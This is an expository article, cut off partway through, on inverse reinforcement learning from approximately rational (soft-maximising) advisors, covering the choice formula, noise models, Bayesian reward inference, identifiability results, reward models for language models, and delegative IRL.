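# Learning values or good actions from an advisor who is only approximately rational

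## The soft-maximiser model of a fallible person

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. For example, a program might watch someone drive and look for goals that would explain the driving. In a closely related method, imitation, the program learns to reproduce the driving without inferring the goals. Researchers use both methods because many tasks are easy to do but hard to specify. Most adults can walk, but very few could write a rule that correctly scores every possible way of walking. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even putting a peg in a hole using a camera requires a non-trivial scoring rule.

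People make mistakes, and a program that learns from people has to allow for this. For example, a driver who misses her exit did not want the ten-minute detour. Researchers usually assume that a person picks better actions more often than worse ones, and a single number sets how much more often. Such a person is called a *soft maximiser* (papers also use "Boltzmann-rational" or "softmax-rational").

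### States, rewards and values

The formal setting is a *Markov decision process*, which has states (the situations a person can be in), actions (what they can do there) and probabilities for which state follows each action. A *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives a number to each action $a$ in each state $s$, and here it stands for what the person values. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, so it fully describes how someone behaves. Later rewards count for less, because a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward $t$ steps away by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 received after ten steps is worth about 0.35 now.

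Immediate reward is a poor guide to whether an action is a good idea, since a pleasant first step can lead somewhere awful. The better guide is the *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the long-run discounted reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting optimally ever after. The *state value* $V(s)$ is the $Q$ of the best action there. Each defines the other:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$$

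Here $s'$ is the next state, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. These are the Bellman equations. In each state, a perfectly rational person takes an action with the highest $Q$.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function $R$ and looks for a good policy. In IRL, the learner sees behaviour and has to find $R$, which requires a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour. One such model is that the person always takes the best action; the soft maximiser is another. The person is a *demonstrator* if the learner only watches them, and an *advisor* if the learner can hand them a decision and then see what they choose.

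Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), distinguish two purposes for inferring a reward function. Sometimes the reward function itself is of interest, as when an economist is eliciting preferences or a poker program could win more by learning that its opponent favours certain hands. At other times the learner only needs to act well, and the reward function is a means to that.

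A learner can in fact act well without ever finding the right reward function. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave an algorithm whose policy performs nearly as well as the expert's, by the expert's own unknown reward, even though it may never recover that reward. The idea is to suppose that reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes on the road and number of left turns. If the learner's trips have the same average feature totals as the driver's, they earn the same reward whatever the weights are. (They also earn no more than the driver did, mistakes included.)

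Copying a person's actions can fail when circumstances change. Suppose a driver always takes the ring road. Copying her works equally well whether she likes speed or dislikes pedestrians, but her reason matters once the learner moves to a city whose fastest road runs past a school. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that for imitation it hardly matters whether the inferred preferences are the true ones, as long as they help, but anyone who wants to understand the person's motives needs the true ones.

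### Why the perfect demonstrator had to go

The original algorithms assumed that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) aims to extract a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". The main problem it addresses is that too many reward functions fit. For instance, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. The paper's solution is to prefer a reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by as wide a margin as possible.

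That works badly on real people. Take a driver who uses one road on nine mornings out of ten and another road on the tenth. If she never errs, the two roads must be exactly tied for best, and the learner can infer nothing more from the nine-to-one split. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argued more generally, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a later family of methods, which also looks for a clear margin, struggles when no single reward function makes the observed behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. This happens often, either because the person is imperfect or because the learner's model of the world leaves out something the person is responding to. A soft maximiser takes every action with some probability, so no demonstration is impossible and the frequencies become evidence. Ramachandran and Amir used this model to update a probability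 distribution over reward functions with each observed action. They tested it in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states on two kinds of simulated demonstrator, one that had stopped learning short of the optimum and one that looked only a fixed number of steps ahead. Their method came closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's algorithm and found better policies. The short-sighted demonstrator is the more interesting case, because its errors came from a limited horizon and not from random noise.

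### The formula

A soft maximiser with *rationality level* $\beta$ chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Suppose our driver is at a junction with three roads home, whose action values are 1, 0.9 and 0: the best road, one almost as good, and a bad one. With $\beta = 2$ the three exponentials are 7.39, 6.05 and 1, which add up to 14.44. Dividing each by the total gives choice probabilities of about 51%, 42% and 7%. Other rationality levels give a very different driver:

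| β | Road worth 1 | Road worth 0.9 | Road worth 0 | Average value obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 |
| 2 | 51% | 42% | 7% | 0.89 |
| 10 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 0.97 |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.7% | practically 0 | 0.999 |

At $\beta = 0$ the driver chooses at random. As $\beta$ goes to infinity she becomes perfect, splitting her choices evenly if several roads tie for best. The small mistake disappears more slowly than the large one. At $\beta = 10$ she practically never takes the bad road, but she still takes the second-best more than a quarter of the time.

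Only differences in value affect the choice. The odds of choosing $a$ over $b$ are $e^{\beta(Q(s,a)-Q(s,b))}$, so adding 100 to the value of every road changes nothing. Multiplying every value by a positive constant does change the odds, but dividing $\beta$ by the same constant restores them. For example, values of 2, 1.8 and 0 with $\beta = 1$ give the same 51%, 42% and 7%. A rationality level therefore has meaning only once the units of reward are fixed, which is part of why a wrong $\beta$ can distort an inference.

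(A warning about names. Skalse and Abate call $\beta$ a "temperature", while Ramachandran and Amir, who write it as $\alpha$, follow the physicists and give that name to its inverse.)

### Where the noise enters

The formula needs a decision about what the person is choosing between, and there are three versions in common use.

**Noise on single actions.** This is the version above, and the one Ramachandran and Amir used. It is slightly odd because $Q$ assumes optimal behaviour from the next step on, so the driver errs at this junction but evaluates her options as though she will never err again. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) describes a self-consistent variant in which the action values come from the person's own noisy policy. The value of a state is then the average of its action values, weighted by how often the person takes each action.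 *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) includes a formulation of this kind. In general, more than one policy can satisfy the self-consistent definition, though Cundy and Filan saw no problems from this in practice.

**Noise on whole trajectories.** A trajectory is a complete path through states and actions. Ziebart and colleagues modelled a person as choosing among whole paths, each with probability proportional to the exponential of its total reward. In their example, three equally good paths lead from A to B, and this model gives each a probability of one third. Noise on single actions instead gives one path 50% and the other two 25% each, because those two share their first stretch and split its probability. The action-level percentages change for the trip from B back to A, although the roads are the same. Under action-level noise, the best policy also may not be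 the most probable one.

Ziebart and colleagues compared the versions on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. On 7,403 withheld trips, the most likely route under the trajectory version overlapped with the real one for 78.8% of the distance, slightly more than the 77.3% with action-level noise. But the trajectory version gave a typical withheld trip almost three times as much probability. Some of this difference may be because Ziebart and colleagues restricted the trajectory version to a fixed class of reasonably good routes, which left fewer routes to share the probability.

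When the options are trajectories, the formula can model much more than demonstrations. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to a person who compares two robot motions or switches a robot off. A person who switches the robot off has chosen "stop here" over "carry on", and the learner can compare the rewards of those two futures.

**Maximum causal entropy.** Here the noise is part of the plan. The person maximises expected reward plus a bonus at every step for varying her actions, equal to $1/\beta$ times the entropy of her choice (entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability). The result is a soft version of the Bellman equations:

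$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{soft}}(s')]$$

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_a e^{\beta Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)}$$

The person then takes action $a$ with probability $e^{\beta(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s))}$. These equations differ from the ordinary ones only in using a "soft maximum" instead of a hard one, and the soft maximum approaches the hard one as $\beta$ grows. "Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the person knows by then, not on how later chance events turn out.

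Skalse and Abate use an example about trains to defend this as a model of limited rationality. One route is direct. Another is slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection, but slower if she misses one. A perfect planner might take the route with connections, but someone who knows she sometimes makes mistakes will probably take the direct one.

This person plans for her own future noise, but only roughly, because the soft value also includes a bonus for variety itself. At the three-road junction with $\beta = 2$, a perfect planner values being there at 1. Someone who merely expected her own slips would value it at the average outcome of her choices, 0.89. The soft value is about 1.33, which the bonus makes higher than the value of the best road. The preference for forgiving situations appears when the number of options is equal. A junction with two roads both worth 1 has a soft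 value of 1.35, while a junction with one road worth 1 and one worth 0 has a soft value of 1.06, although a perfect planner would value the two junctions equally.

If actions have certain outcomes and the starting state is fixed, the causal-entropy version and the trajectory version coincide. When outcomes depend on chance, the two can differ greatly. Gleave and Toyer give the example of a safe two-step route to a goal worth 1, and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise lands in a state worth −100. Multiplying the trajectory formula by the probabilities of chance events treats luck as something a person can choose. The lucky path incurs a penalty of $\log 2$ for its 50% chance, and the disaster barely counts against the shortcut because the formula treats it as a separate, improbable path. For someone who discounts the future steeply enough, the formula then favours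 the shortcut, even though its expected return is far worse. Ziebart and colleagues had acknowledged this limitation and offered the formula only for settings where chance has little effect on behaviour, which plausibly include road networks.

### Why an exponential?

Many formulas favour better actions over worse ones. Three arguments lead to this one, but none of them settles whether people actually behave this way. People's mistakes seem to have much more structure than the formula implies.

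The oldest of the three comes from the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the odds between two options should not depend on which other options are available. If a driver chooses the first road over the second by 51 to 42, closing the third should not change that ratio. This *choice axiom* implies that each option has a positive weight and that a person chooses each option in proportion to its weight. The axiom does not determine how weight depends on value, which requires a further assumption. For example, if adding the same amount to every value does not change the choice probabilities, the weight must be $e^{\beta Q}$.

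The soft maximiser satisfies this independence principle exactly, although Cundy and Filan write that it violates it. The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that people do not satisfy the principle. Suppose the best road gains an identical twin. The formula gives 34% to each twin, 28% to the second-best road, worth 0.9, and 5% to the bad one. The second-best road has lost a third of its traffic, even though the twin offers nothing new. The three paths from A to B raised the same difficulty, since there too the answer depended on what counted as a separate option.

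Economists usually derive the formula from errors of perception. In the *logit model*, the driver picks the road with the highest perceived value, which is $Q(s,a)$ plus a random error drawn independently for each road. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side) with scale $1/\beta$, her choice probabilities are exactly those of the soft maximiser. The typical size of an error is then about $1.28/\beta$. At $\beta = 2$ that is 0.64, so she often misses the gap of 0.1 between the two good roads but usually notices the gap of 1. Normally distributed errors give a similar but not identical rule. The result also requires the errors to be independent, which is unrealistic for twin roads because a driver who misjudges one will surely misjudge the other in the same way.

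Jeon and colleagues start instead from Herbert Simon's idea that people *satisfice*, or settle for an option that is good enough rather than search for the best. Suppose the learner knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best by $\epsilon$ on average. Many distributions fit this. Under the principle of maximum entropy, the learner chooses the most spread-out one, because any other would assume a pattern without evidence. Maximising $-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ while holding the average value fixed gives $\log p(a) = \beta Q(s,a) + \text{constant}$, which is the soft maximiser again, with $\beta$ as the multiplier that enforces the constraint. Each shortfall corresponds to exactly one $\beta$. In the example, the shortfall is 0.11 when $\beta = 2$ and 0.37 when choices are random. A person who did worse than chance would have a negative $\beta$.

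Jeon and colleagues conclude that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent, which is too strong. Simon's satisficer rejects any option below her threshold, so with a threshold of 0.85 she would never take the road worth 0, whereas the soft maximiser takes it 7% of the time. The derivation constrains only the average value of a person's choices, and a person can reach a good average while making an occasional terrible choice.

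A related argument assumes that thinking takes effort. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun worked it out in 2013, and Cundy and Filan summarise it. A person starts with default probabilities over her actions and can spend effort on shifting them towards the better ones. The effort grows with the distance between the old and new probabilities, which Ortega and Braun measure by relative entropy. If she starts out indifferent between her actions, the best trade-off between value gained and effort spent is the soft maximiser's policy, and a high $\beta$ means that thinking takes little effort. If she starts with habits, the formula multiplies each exponential by the habitual probability of that action. In both cases, she spends more effort when the actions differ more in value. At $\beta = 2$, a driver who starts out indifferent between two roads picks the better one about 55% of the time if their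 values differ by 0.1, and almost always if they differ by 10.

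## The view that mistakes reveal how much the person cares

Many researchers infer how much two options differ in value to a person from how often she picks the worse one. If two drivers have the same β, and one takes the better of two roads 55% of the time while the other takes it 99% of the time, then the roads must differ little in value to the first driver and much more to the second. On this view mistakes are useful data, because a choice that never varies shows which option is better but not by how much.

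*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two teachers compare option A with a slightly worse option B. One teacher is perfectly rational and picks A every time, so the learner finds out only that A is better. The other sometimes mixes up options of similar value and so usually picks A but occasionally B, which shows the learner that the gap is small.

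### From choices to a posterior over rewards

Bayesian IRL does this with Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function $R$. For each candidate it computes the action values $Q_R$ that the person would have if $R$ were her reward, and the soft-maximiser formula turns those into choice probabilities. After the learner sees actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$ in states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, the updated probability of each candidate is

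$$P(R \mid \text{choices}) \;\propto\; P(R)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta Q_R(s_i,a_i)}}{\sum_{a} e^{\beta Q_R(s_i,a)}}$$

so candidates gain probability when they made the observed choices likely.

A learner watches the driver with three roads home and $\beta = 2$, and considers only two possibilities, each with a starting probability of 50%. In the first, the roads are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and she takes them 51%, 42% and 7% of the time. In the second, they are worth 1, 0.2 and 0, and she takes them 75%, 15% and 10% of the time. On the first morning she takes the middle road. This is 2.8 times as likely if that road is worth 0.9 as if it is worth 0.2, so the probability of 0.9 rises to 74%. The next morning she takes the best road, which is more likely if the middle road is worth 0.2, so the probability of 0.9 falls to 66%. If after ten mornings she has taken the best road five times, the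 middle road four times and the worst road once, the probability of 0.9 is 86%.

Now suppose the driver is perfect. She takes the best road every morning, as both candidates predict, so the learner stays at 50% no matter how many mornings it observes.

Realistic problems have far more than two candidate reward functions, and computing $Q_R$ for each one requires solving a decision problem. Jeon and colleagues note that the exact update is often intractable. Researchers therefore approximate the posterior or find only the single reward function that makes the data most likely, as Ziebart and colleagues did in maximum-entropy IRL.

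### Reading the gaps off the frequencies

When the learner has seen many choices in the same state, it can do without candidates and invert the formula directly:

$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) \;=\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{P(a \mid s)}{P(b \mid s)}$$

The driver takes the best road on 51% of her trips, the middle one on 42% and the bad one on 7%. The log-odds of the best road over the middle one are $\log(51/42) = 0.19$, and dividing by 2 gives a gap of 0.10. The log-odds of the best road over the bad one are $\log(51/7) = 1.99$, and dividing by 2 gives a gap of 0.99. The true gaps are 0.1 and 1, and the small difference comes from rounding the percentages.

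The learner still cannot determine the overall level of the values, and if it has no idea of β, it cannot determine the size of the gaps either. A learner that assumed $\beta = 4$ would infer gaps half as large, but one would still be ten times the other.

These are gaps in long-run value, and recovering a reward function from them takes another step. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) shows that this step can be almost trivial in the maximum-causal-entropy model. With $\beta = 1$, the reward for each action can be the logarithm of its probability, $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which for the driver gives −0.67, −0.87 and −2.67. The soft value of every state is then $\log \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = \log 1 = 0$, so the future never affects her choice, and she takes each road with exactly the observed probability.

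This reward usually isn't her real one, but it gives the right difference in value between any two policies as long as the environment and discount factor stay the same. A program that has only learned to imitate her choice probabilities accurately can therefore work out which of two policies she would prefer, and by how much (in units set by β). To single out one reward function, the learner has to add an assumption. Economists often assume, for example, that doing nothing earns zero in every state.

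### What unlimited data would settle

Skalse and Abate work out exactly what remains ambiguous when the learner has unlimited data and the right behavioural model. For the soft maximiser, their answer involves two ways of changing a reward function without changing her behaviour. In both, the reward may also depend on the next state $s'$.

The first is *potential shaping*. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state and replace the reward by

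$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and a bridge has a potential of 10 while everywhere else has 0. Driving onto the bridge adds 9 to the reward. Driving off it one step later subtracts 10 from the reward, which is discounted to 9, so the two cancel. A driver who starts on the bridge loses 10 whichever route she takes.

The second is *redistribution over next states*. Suppose one road has a level crossing whose barrier is down half the time. A reward of 2 whether the barrier is up or down has the same average as a reward of 4 when it is up and 0 when it is down. She chooses the road but doesn't control the barrier, so nothing she does can distinguish these two reward functions.

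Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions produce the same soft-maximising policy if and only if they differ by these two changes (Theorem 45), and the same holds for maximum causal entropy (Theorem 46). Neither change affects which of two policies earns more, so softmax behaviour determines the whole ordering of policies, from best to worst (Corollary 48). This is a strong result, but it holds only if the model is right and the learner uses the reward in the environment where it learned it.

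A perfect demonstrator reveals much less about the rewards. The learner could replace her value function with any other and adjust the rewards to match, as long as the same actions stay best (Theorem 47). For example, a perfect driver takes the first road whether the three roads are worth 1, 0.9 and 0 or 1, 0 and 0.9. Unless the environment has a single state and just two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal policies but order the other policies differently (Proposition 49). In a few cases, the optimal actions do determine the whole ordering. If two of three roads tie for best, for instance, the third must be worse.

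Even the optimal policies are safe only if the perfect demonstrator uses every option that ties for best. If two roads are equally good and she always takes the same one out of habit, the learner can't tell that the other is just as good.

How much this matters depends on what the learner has to do. If it only has to drive home, it only needs to know the best road. But if it has to choose between two driving programs, one that sometimes takes the second road by mistake and one that sometimes takes the third, data from a perfect driver can't show which program she would prefer.

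### How much noise is best

A driver who chooses at random reveals nothing, and a perfect driver reveals only which road is best, so the most informative driver is somewhere in between. With three roads, a perfect driver's choices can follow only seven patterns, one for each set of roads that might tie for best. The percentages with which a soft maximiser chooses each road vary continuously, so they can also show how strongly the driver prefers one road to another.

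Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, used mutual information to measure how much seeing a person's behaviour reduces uncertainty about their reward. They proved that soft-maximising behaviour can be "arbitrarily more informative" than perfect behaviour. They then ran simulations in 20 random environments with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate reward functions, using exact Bayesian inference. After 30 observed steps, a demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ left the learner with a better posterior than a perfect demonstrator did. Two demonstrators with systematic errors about chance events did better still. Many other settings did worse than perfect choice, especially at the extremes. In all of these comparisons, the learner knew exactly how the demonstrator went wrong. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can check the learner's answer against a real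 person's true reward function.

The case of two options is simple enough to work out by hand. What follows is a calculation from the model, not a measurement of people. Suppose the options differ in value by $\Delta$, the learner knows β, and it sees $n$ independent choices. The person picks the better option with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. The observed log-odds have a standard error of roughly $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, and the learner divides them by β to estimate the gap, so

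$$\text{SE}(\hat\Delta) \approx \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} = \frac{2\Delta}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\cosh(\beta\Delta/2)}{\beta\Delta}$$

Raising β helps at first, because dividing by a larger number shrinks the error. But it also makes mistakes rarer, and eventually there are too few to estimate their rate well. Setting the derivative of the error with respect to β to zero gives $(\beta\Delta/2)\tanh(\beta\Delta/2) = 1$, so $\beta\Delta \approx 2.4$. At that point the person picks the better option about 92% of the time.

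| βΔ | Share of choices for the better option | Choices needed for a standard error of 10% of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 230 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 |

(The last row is only a rough guide, because in 22,000 choices the learner would expect to see a single mistake.)

The best β is 2.4 for a gap of 1 and 24 for a gap of 0.1, so a careless person is better for measuring large differences and a careful one for small differences. This suggests choosing the teacher to suit the question, and Barnett and colleagues built an algorithm that does so. It assumes that the learner knows each teacher's β. Before each question, the learner calculates how accurate its beliefs would be, on average, after each teacher's answer, and asks the teacher who would help most. Barnett and colleagues found that this is often one of the less rational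 teachers. They also proved that the learner's beliefs converge to the true reward if the questions are random and every teacher's β is positive and finite.

Their paper has a warning for designers of such systems, who often choose questions whose answers will eliminate as much of the space of candidate rewards as possible. The most rational teacher always ranks highest by that measure because her answers are the most decisive, but the resulting beliefs may be less accurate.

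None of this helps a learner that only needs to identify the better option. For that learner, fewer mistakes are always better. One answer from a person who never makes mistakes is enough, while the majority of three answers from someone who is right 92% of the time is still wrong about 2% of the time.

For whole decision problems, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Belomestny, Naumov and Samsonov, 2025) gives error bounds for a method that first fits the expert's choice probabilities and then reconstructs the smallest reward function (in the least-squares sense) that would produce them. If the learner's family of policies is rich enough, the squared error in that reward falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of observed steps. This looks much better than the last row of the table because the bound weights each action by how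 often the expert takes it, so a badly wrong value for something she almost never does adds little to the measured error.

### A person who is still learning

A person is often still learning her own values and options, but so far we have assumed that she knows both and only chooses noisily. For example, someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers, and the service has to guess her tastes from what she watches in the meantime.

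Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this with two agents in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. The *learner* (here the person) acts repeatedly and sees the rewards. The *predictor* sees only the learner's actions and has to guess the reward function at every step. How well the predictor can do this depends on whether the learner's mistakes die out.

In one version of the problem, the person's mistakes do reveal how much she cares. She is a *no-regret* learner, meaning that her total regret after $T$ steps, the reward she has lost compared with always taking the best action, is at most $f(T)$, where $f(T)/T$ goes to zero. The predictor can then find good actions by guessing that her last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. Someone who acted on these guesses would copy her one step late. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the delay loses at most 1, so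 the copier's total loss is at most $1 + f(T)$. With several states, the predictor remembers her last action in each, and the bound becomes the number of states plus $f(T)$.

The predictor cannot do much better than that. Suppose the advisor has two actions and always takes the first. She has no regret if the rewards are 1 and 0, or if they are ½ and ½. These two reward functions differ by ½ on each action, so every guess is off by at least ¼ for one of them. Over $T$ steps, any predictor's total error is at least $T/4$ under one of the two. A similar argument shows that the predictor cannot in general recover the choice probabilities of a soft maximiser with the advisor's reward function.

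This is a worst case, in which the learner knows the answer from the start. A learner that explores reveals more, but slowly. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) cites a proof by Guo and colleagues (2022) that the error in estimating an inferior option's reward is at least $1/16$ divided by the square root of the expected number of times the learner tries that option. Efficient learners try each inferior option only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds, so going from a thousand rounds to a million lowers this bound by only about 30%.

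In the other version of the problem the mistakes never stop. The person is a soft maximiser with a fixed β, acting on an estimate $\hat R_t$ of her own reward function that improves with experience. Her total estimation error by time $T$ is at most $f(T)$, which again grows more slowly than $T$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an *averaging* estimator, which takes the share $p_t(a)$ of her past choices that went to each action and inverts the softmax:

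$$R_t(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p_t(a)}{g_t} + c$$

Here $g_t$ is the geometric mean of the shares of all the actions, and $c$ is the average reward, which the predictor has to assume. With the driver's shares of 51%, 42% and 7%, the part before $c$ is about 0.37, 0.27 and −0.63, and setting $c = 0.63$ recovers rewards of roughly 1, 0.9 and 0.

The estimator counts her early, ill-informed choices equally with her later ones, but the early ones matter less as the data grows. If her total error grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, then with high probability the predictor's total error also grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, up to a logarithmic factor. Its average error per step then shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt T$, so a hundred times as much data cuts the average error to about a tenth. A similar result holds with several states if errors count for less in states she rarely visits.

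| What the predictor has to get right | Person whose mistakes die out | Person who settles into softmax choice |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Total loss at most 1 + f(T) | About √T conjectured |
| Softmax choice probabilities | Error can grow in proportion to T | About √T conjectured |
| The reward of every action | Error can grow in proportion to T | At most about √T |

The $\sqrt T$ bound counts errors only after the advisor has tried every action, which could take very long if there are many. It also contains a factor of one over the probability of her rarest action. For the driver, this factor is about 14 at $\beta = 2$. At $\beta = 10$ she is nearly a perfect maximiser and takes the bad road once in 30,000 trips, so the factor is 30,000 and her choices are almost as uninformative as a perfect maximiser's.

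Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave two conjectures open. The first is that, with a single state, some algorithm can predict the soft maximiser's choice probabilities with a total error of order $\beta\sqrt{kT}$ for $k$ actions, measured by KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ). The second extends this to many states, with an extra factor that is polynomial in the number of states and actions. Either would also limit the loss from acting on the predictions. The averaging estimator already limits this loss to some extent, since if its guess is within $e$ for every action, the chosen action is at most $2e$ worse than the best. The conjectured bounds would not include the factor for rare actions.

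Petriconi and colleagues instead try to recover what the demonstrator currently believes about the gaps, whether or not she is right. They study learners that approximate *Thompson sampling*, which draws a plausible value for each option from the learner's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. Such a learner varies her choices because she is unsure. Her uncertainty plays the role of $1/\beta$ in a soft maximiser, and it shrinks as she gains experience. An observer who knows her initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are can compute her current uncertainty from the number of times she has tried each option, then invert her choice probabilities to find the gaps she believes in.

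The inversion becomes unstable once the learner settles on one option, because a small error in a probability near 0 or 1 produces a large error in the gap. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which she picks an option other than her favourite and both options have a reasonable probability. A stricter threshold makes each estimate more reliable but leaves fewer rounds to use. In their simulations with four options, the usable share of rounds falls towards zero as the learner converges, so an observer has to estimate what she thinks of the alternatives while she is still trying them.

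### Other kinds of feedback as soft choices

The same inference works for the other kinds of feedback that Jeon and colleagues treat as soft choices. To use a new kind, the learner has to specify which options the person had and what robot behaviour each option stands for. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reward of the behaviour it stands for, or the average reward if it could stand for several.

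| Feedback | What the person could have chosen | What robot or human behaviour it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two motions | Either motion | That motion |
| Pushing a robot's arm | Any push | The planned motion, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Giving an instruction | Any other instruction | A random motion that fits the words |
| Praise or punishment | Either one | What the robot did (praise), or what she had expected it to do (punishment) |
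| Leaving a room in some state | Any other state of the room | Past human behaviour that would have led to it |

The options the person passed over often matter as much as the one she chose. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. The last row covers evidence that nobody meant to give. If a carpet lies across the shortest way through a room and has no footprints on it, people have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too.

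Each kind of feedback gives a probability for what the person did, so the learner can combine different kinds by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. In simulations, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most useful feedback at first, when the learner knew little, and that comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Their framework doesn't specify which β to use for each kind. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) addresses that question. The learner also has to guess the option set whenever the person doesn't choose from an explicit list, and it may guess wrong.

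Comparisons are the simplest case and the most widely used. With only two options, the soft-maximiser formula becomes the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\,(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Developers use this model to train language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a neural network called a *reward model* learns to score answers so that the recorded preferences become as likely as possible. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. They usually treat all the raters as one person with $\beta = 1$, which sets the unit of reward. An answer that 73% of raters prefer then scores about 1 point higher than the other answer, and one that 92% prefer scores about 2.4 points higher.

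If all the raters prefer A, a larger gap never makes the votes less likely, so the votes on that pair set no upper limit on it. The reward model's estimate then stays finite only because of other comparisons or limits that the developers put on training. With a few dissenting votes, the gap could be estimated from that pair alone. But the formula counts every dissenting vote as a mistake, and some raters may dissent because they want something else. If 45% of them sincerely prefer short answers and the rest prefer long ones, the reward model will score answers as if length hardly mattered to anyone.

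## The view that a learner should ask: delegating decisions to a soft-maximising advisor

A learner that only studies past choices can do little harm while its guesses are still poor, but one that has to act in the meantime may do something irreversible. It would help if the learner could hand difficult decisions to a person who knows better. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) gives conditions under which this works. The learner starts out knowing neither the environment nor the reward function, and at any step it can pass the decision to an advisor who knows both. Kosoy proved that with a long enough planning horizon, the learner does almost as well as if it had known both from the start. The result holds even if the advisor makes mistakes, as long as serious ones are rare enough.

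### Why the learner needs help

Suppose a learner has to go through one of two doors. In one possible world, the left door leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the right door to a reward of 0. In another, the rewards are swapped, and the learner cannot tell beforehand which world it is in. If it goes left with probability $p$, it loses a share $1-p$ of the available value in the first world and $p$ in the second. At least one of these is a half or more, so no policy does well in both worlds.

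The bad room is a *trap*, a state from which the learner can never recover the long-run value it has lost. Without traps, a learner can try everything and learn from the results, since a few bad steps lose little value over a long life. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's later survey of her research programme, uses a pair of environments like those in the two-door example to show that no learner can have a useful guarantee for every environment a computer could simulate.

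A Bayesian learner that gives every untried action some chance of being a trap may be too cautious to try anything new, which Kosoy calls "Bayesian paranoia". A bolder learner explores and eventually falls into a trap. An advisor who knows where the traps are can help the learner avoid both problems, and her choices also show what is worth doing.

### What the learner can do and see

At each step the learner either takes an action itself or delegates to the advisor, who picks the action while the learner observes her choice and what happens next. An action affects the world in the same way whoever takes it. The learner never observes rewards, so it has to infer the reward function from the advisor's behaviour. Kosoy describes this as a special case of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a game in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows.

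The environment can be more general than a Markov decision process. What happens next may depend on everything that has happened so far, so $Q$ and $V$ are now values given a whole history.

Kosoy also measures value differently. She writes the discount factor as $\gamma = e^{-1/t}$, where $t$ is the planning horizon in steps, and divides the discounted sum of rewards by the sum of the discount weights:

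$$U = \frac{\sum_{n} e^{-n/t}\, r_n}{\sum_{n} e^{-n/t}}$$

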